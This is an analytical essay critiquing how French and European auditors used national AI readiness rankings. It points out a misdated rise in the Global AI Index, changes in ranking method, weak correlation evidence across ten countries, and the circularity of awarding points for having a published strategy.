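The Cour des comptes reported that France had climbed from 13th place in the Global AI Index published in September 2024 to fifth in September 2025. The climb seems real, but the dates are wrong. EUROSAI's copy of the ranking published on 19 September 2024 already has France in fifth place. The Moroccan news site Barlaman Today described France's jump to fifth two days later, in *Morocco Lags Behind in Global AI Race, Ranks 79th in 2024 Index* (2024).

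The 2024 ranking was the fifth edition, and Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* describes the next one as the sixth, so there was no edition in between. The Taipei Times (2025) reported in December that France came sixth in that next edition, behind South Korea. The 13th place must therefore come from before September 2024, most likely from the 2023 edition. The French auditors may have seen the 2024 ranking on the index's website in September 2025 and taken it for a new one.

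The mistake matters because the auditors listed France's rise among the first results of the strategy's second phase. On 19 September 2024, the state had not yet committed any money to the IA Clusters, the phase's largest item. Earlier research spending may have helped France climb, but most of the second phase came too late to contribute. France then fell one place while more of the money was reaching its recipients, but this isn't evidence against the strategy either, since a country can improve and still be overtaken.

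France's best category in the 2024 ranking was development, where it came fourth. This is consistent with a young industry growing fast. According to the Cour des comptes, France had one company working on generative models at the beginning of 2023 and about ten within months. Barlaman Today also mentions a surge of investment in generative AI.

The method changed as well. The index grew from 62 countries and 111 indicators in 2023, according to Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index*, to 83 countries and 122 indicators in 2024. Adding countries can lower a country's rank but hardly ever raise it, so the extra countries cannot explain France's rise, though the new indicators could. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024) reports that the United Arab Emirates rose in the same edition from 39th to ninth for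 development and from 34th to 12th for research. No country's research improves that much in a year, so new indicators or better data probably explain much of the rise, and France may have benefited from them too. The publisher could settle the question by recalculating the 2023 ranking with the 2024 indicators.

Oxford Insights' new method had a similar effect. China rose from 23rd to eighth between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Canada fell from sixth to 12th. Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise to growing evidence of what it can do, and think its true position is even higher. They may be right, but the two editions used different methods, so comparing their rankings cannot show how much a country changed.

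France wants its research institutions to rank first in the EU by 2030, and the government measures this with the Global AI Index and Stanford's ranking. It adopted the target in 2024, and by the end of that year France was already ahead of every other EU country in both. France was fifth to Germany's seventh in one, and sixth to Germany's eighth in the other. If the target refers to the overall rankings, France met it almost as soon as the government set it.

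Those overall rankings also include factors outside research institutions' control, such as private investment. The Cour des comptes partly avoided this problem by looking only at Stanford's results for research, education and infrastructure, where France rose from fifth in 2021 to third in 2023. This is better evidence than the Global AI Index figures because both rankings come from the same release of Stanford's tool. But choosing three of eight pillars after seeing the results makes it easy to find a favourable trend, even if the choice is sensible.

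### Ten countries, three indices

EUROSAI checked how well three indices agree: the Global AI Index, Oxford Insights' index and the Global Innovation Index, which is a ranking of innovation in general by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The auditors calculated Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1, for ten countries. Oxford Insights gives scores, where high is good, while the other two give ranks, where low is good, so a negative correlation between Oxford Insights' index and either of the others means they agree.

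The table below shows four of the audit's ten correlations. The 95 percent intervals are an added calculation based on the sample of ten.

| Oxford Insights measure | Compared with | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology sector | Global AI Index, innovation | −0.95 | −0.99 to −0.80 |
| Technology sector | Global Innovation Index, human capital | −0.87 | −0.97 to −0.53 |
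| Data and infrastructure | Global AI Index, innovation | −0.53 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Data and infrastructure | Global Innovation Index, infrastructure | −0.32 | −0.79 to 0.39 |

The indices rank countries' technology sectors very similarly, partly because they use similar measures. Oxford's technology score includes AI research papers and research spending, and the Global AI Index's innovation pillar combines research and development. Indices that count the same papers will tend to rank countries alike, whether or not paper counts are a good measure of anything else.

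EUROSAI misreads the −0.32 correlation as a sign that infrastructure alone does not predict success. Both variables measure infrastructure, so the weak correlation mostly suggests that the two publishers define it differently. Oxford's measure, for instance, includes open data and the gender gap in internet access. The comparison with innovation is more relevant, but it covers only ten countries, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

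The auditors also conclude that talent drives a country's AI capacity and that the best performers combine it with good governance. Correlations cannot establish causation, and none of the ten correlations they published includes a measure of governance. In a rough check using the rankings in the audit's appendix, Oxford's government score and the Global AI Index's rank for government strategy have a correlation of about −0.68 across the ten participating countries that appear in all three indices. The publishers agree less about governments than about technology sectors, and neither measure shows whether a government can test a model.

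### Points for having a plan

Rankings become circular when a government earns points for publishing a strategy and then cites its higher rank as proof that the strategy works. Georgia, by contrast, had no national AI strategy in 2023 and scored zero for Vision in Oxford's index, according to IDFI's *Georgia's AI Readiness Index Results*. Its overall score rose slightly that year, but it fell from 88th to 99th, partly because the index had added 12 countries.

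Switzerland's case was probably more dramatic. In 2024 it scored 61 for its technology sector and 88 for data and infrastructure, close to France's 64 and 89. But it scored only 59 for government, compared with France's 85, and came 30th overall while France came fourth. The low government score suggests that Switzerland got zero for Vision, the strategy indicator. If so, publishing a strategy that earned full marks would have lifted it to seventh, even with no new researchers, computers or inspectors. Without that indicator, and assuming that France got full marks for it, the government scores would be about 80 for France and 79 for Switzerland.

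A readiness index can reasonably include whether a country has a strategy. A government that has agreed on a plan may well be better at coordinating its ministries, and Oxford's 2025 version also covers whether the government has assigned resources to that plan. The reasoning is circular only when someone uses the same index to judge the strategy. An evaluator can avoid this by removing every indicator that the strategy satisfies merely by existing, then checking whether the country still rose.

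France's use of rankings is only partly circular, because the Global AI Index has six categories besides government strategy and France did better in some of them. But a ministry whose target is a ranking has a reason to favor whatever the publisher counts. Erkkilä (2023) found that AI metrics frame AI as a matter of competitiveness, openness and competition for talent. A government trying to climb the rankings would fund start-ups and recruit researchers before it hired model testers.

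### What rankings are still good for

Rankings are most useful when readers look at the parts rather than the overall place. Taiwan came 16th in the 2025 Global AI Index, and the head of its Industrial Development Administration, Chiou Chyou-huey, used the results to name three weaknesses: too few senior AI specialists, too few AI businesses and too little development of new technology. Officials could then investigate these weaknesses, though the index did not prove that they were Taiwan's biggest problems. Similarly, Saudi Arabia's first place for government strategy in 2024 is more informative alongside its 60th place for talent.

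The indices can distinguish countries that are far apart. France and Germany may swap places when a publisher adds a few indicators, but neither is likely to swap with a country 50 places below. WIPO is more open about the uncertainty in close rankings than most publishers of AI rankings. Its *France ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) gives a confidence interval for France's rank and warns that changes in data and method affect comparisons between years. Publishers of AI rankings could do the same, which would make it harder for governments to celebrate a gain of one place.

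A tool that applies one method to every year is much better for measuring change over time than past editions. The 2024 version of Stanford's tool ranked countries for each year from 2017 to 2023, so an evaluator could compare a country before and after its strategy without a change of method distorting the results.

The data that governments publish now cannot support a good ranking of safety capacity. A table of filled posts, annual budgets, access agreements and legal powers, with gaps where a government discloses nothing, would be more useful than a score. It would not require weighting the items, and a government could not improve its entry by publishing another plan.
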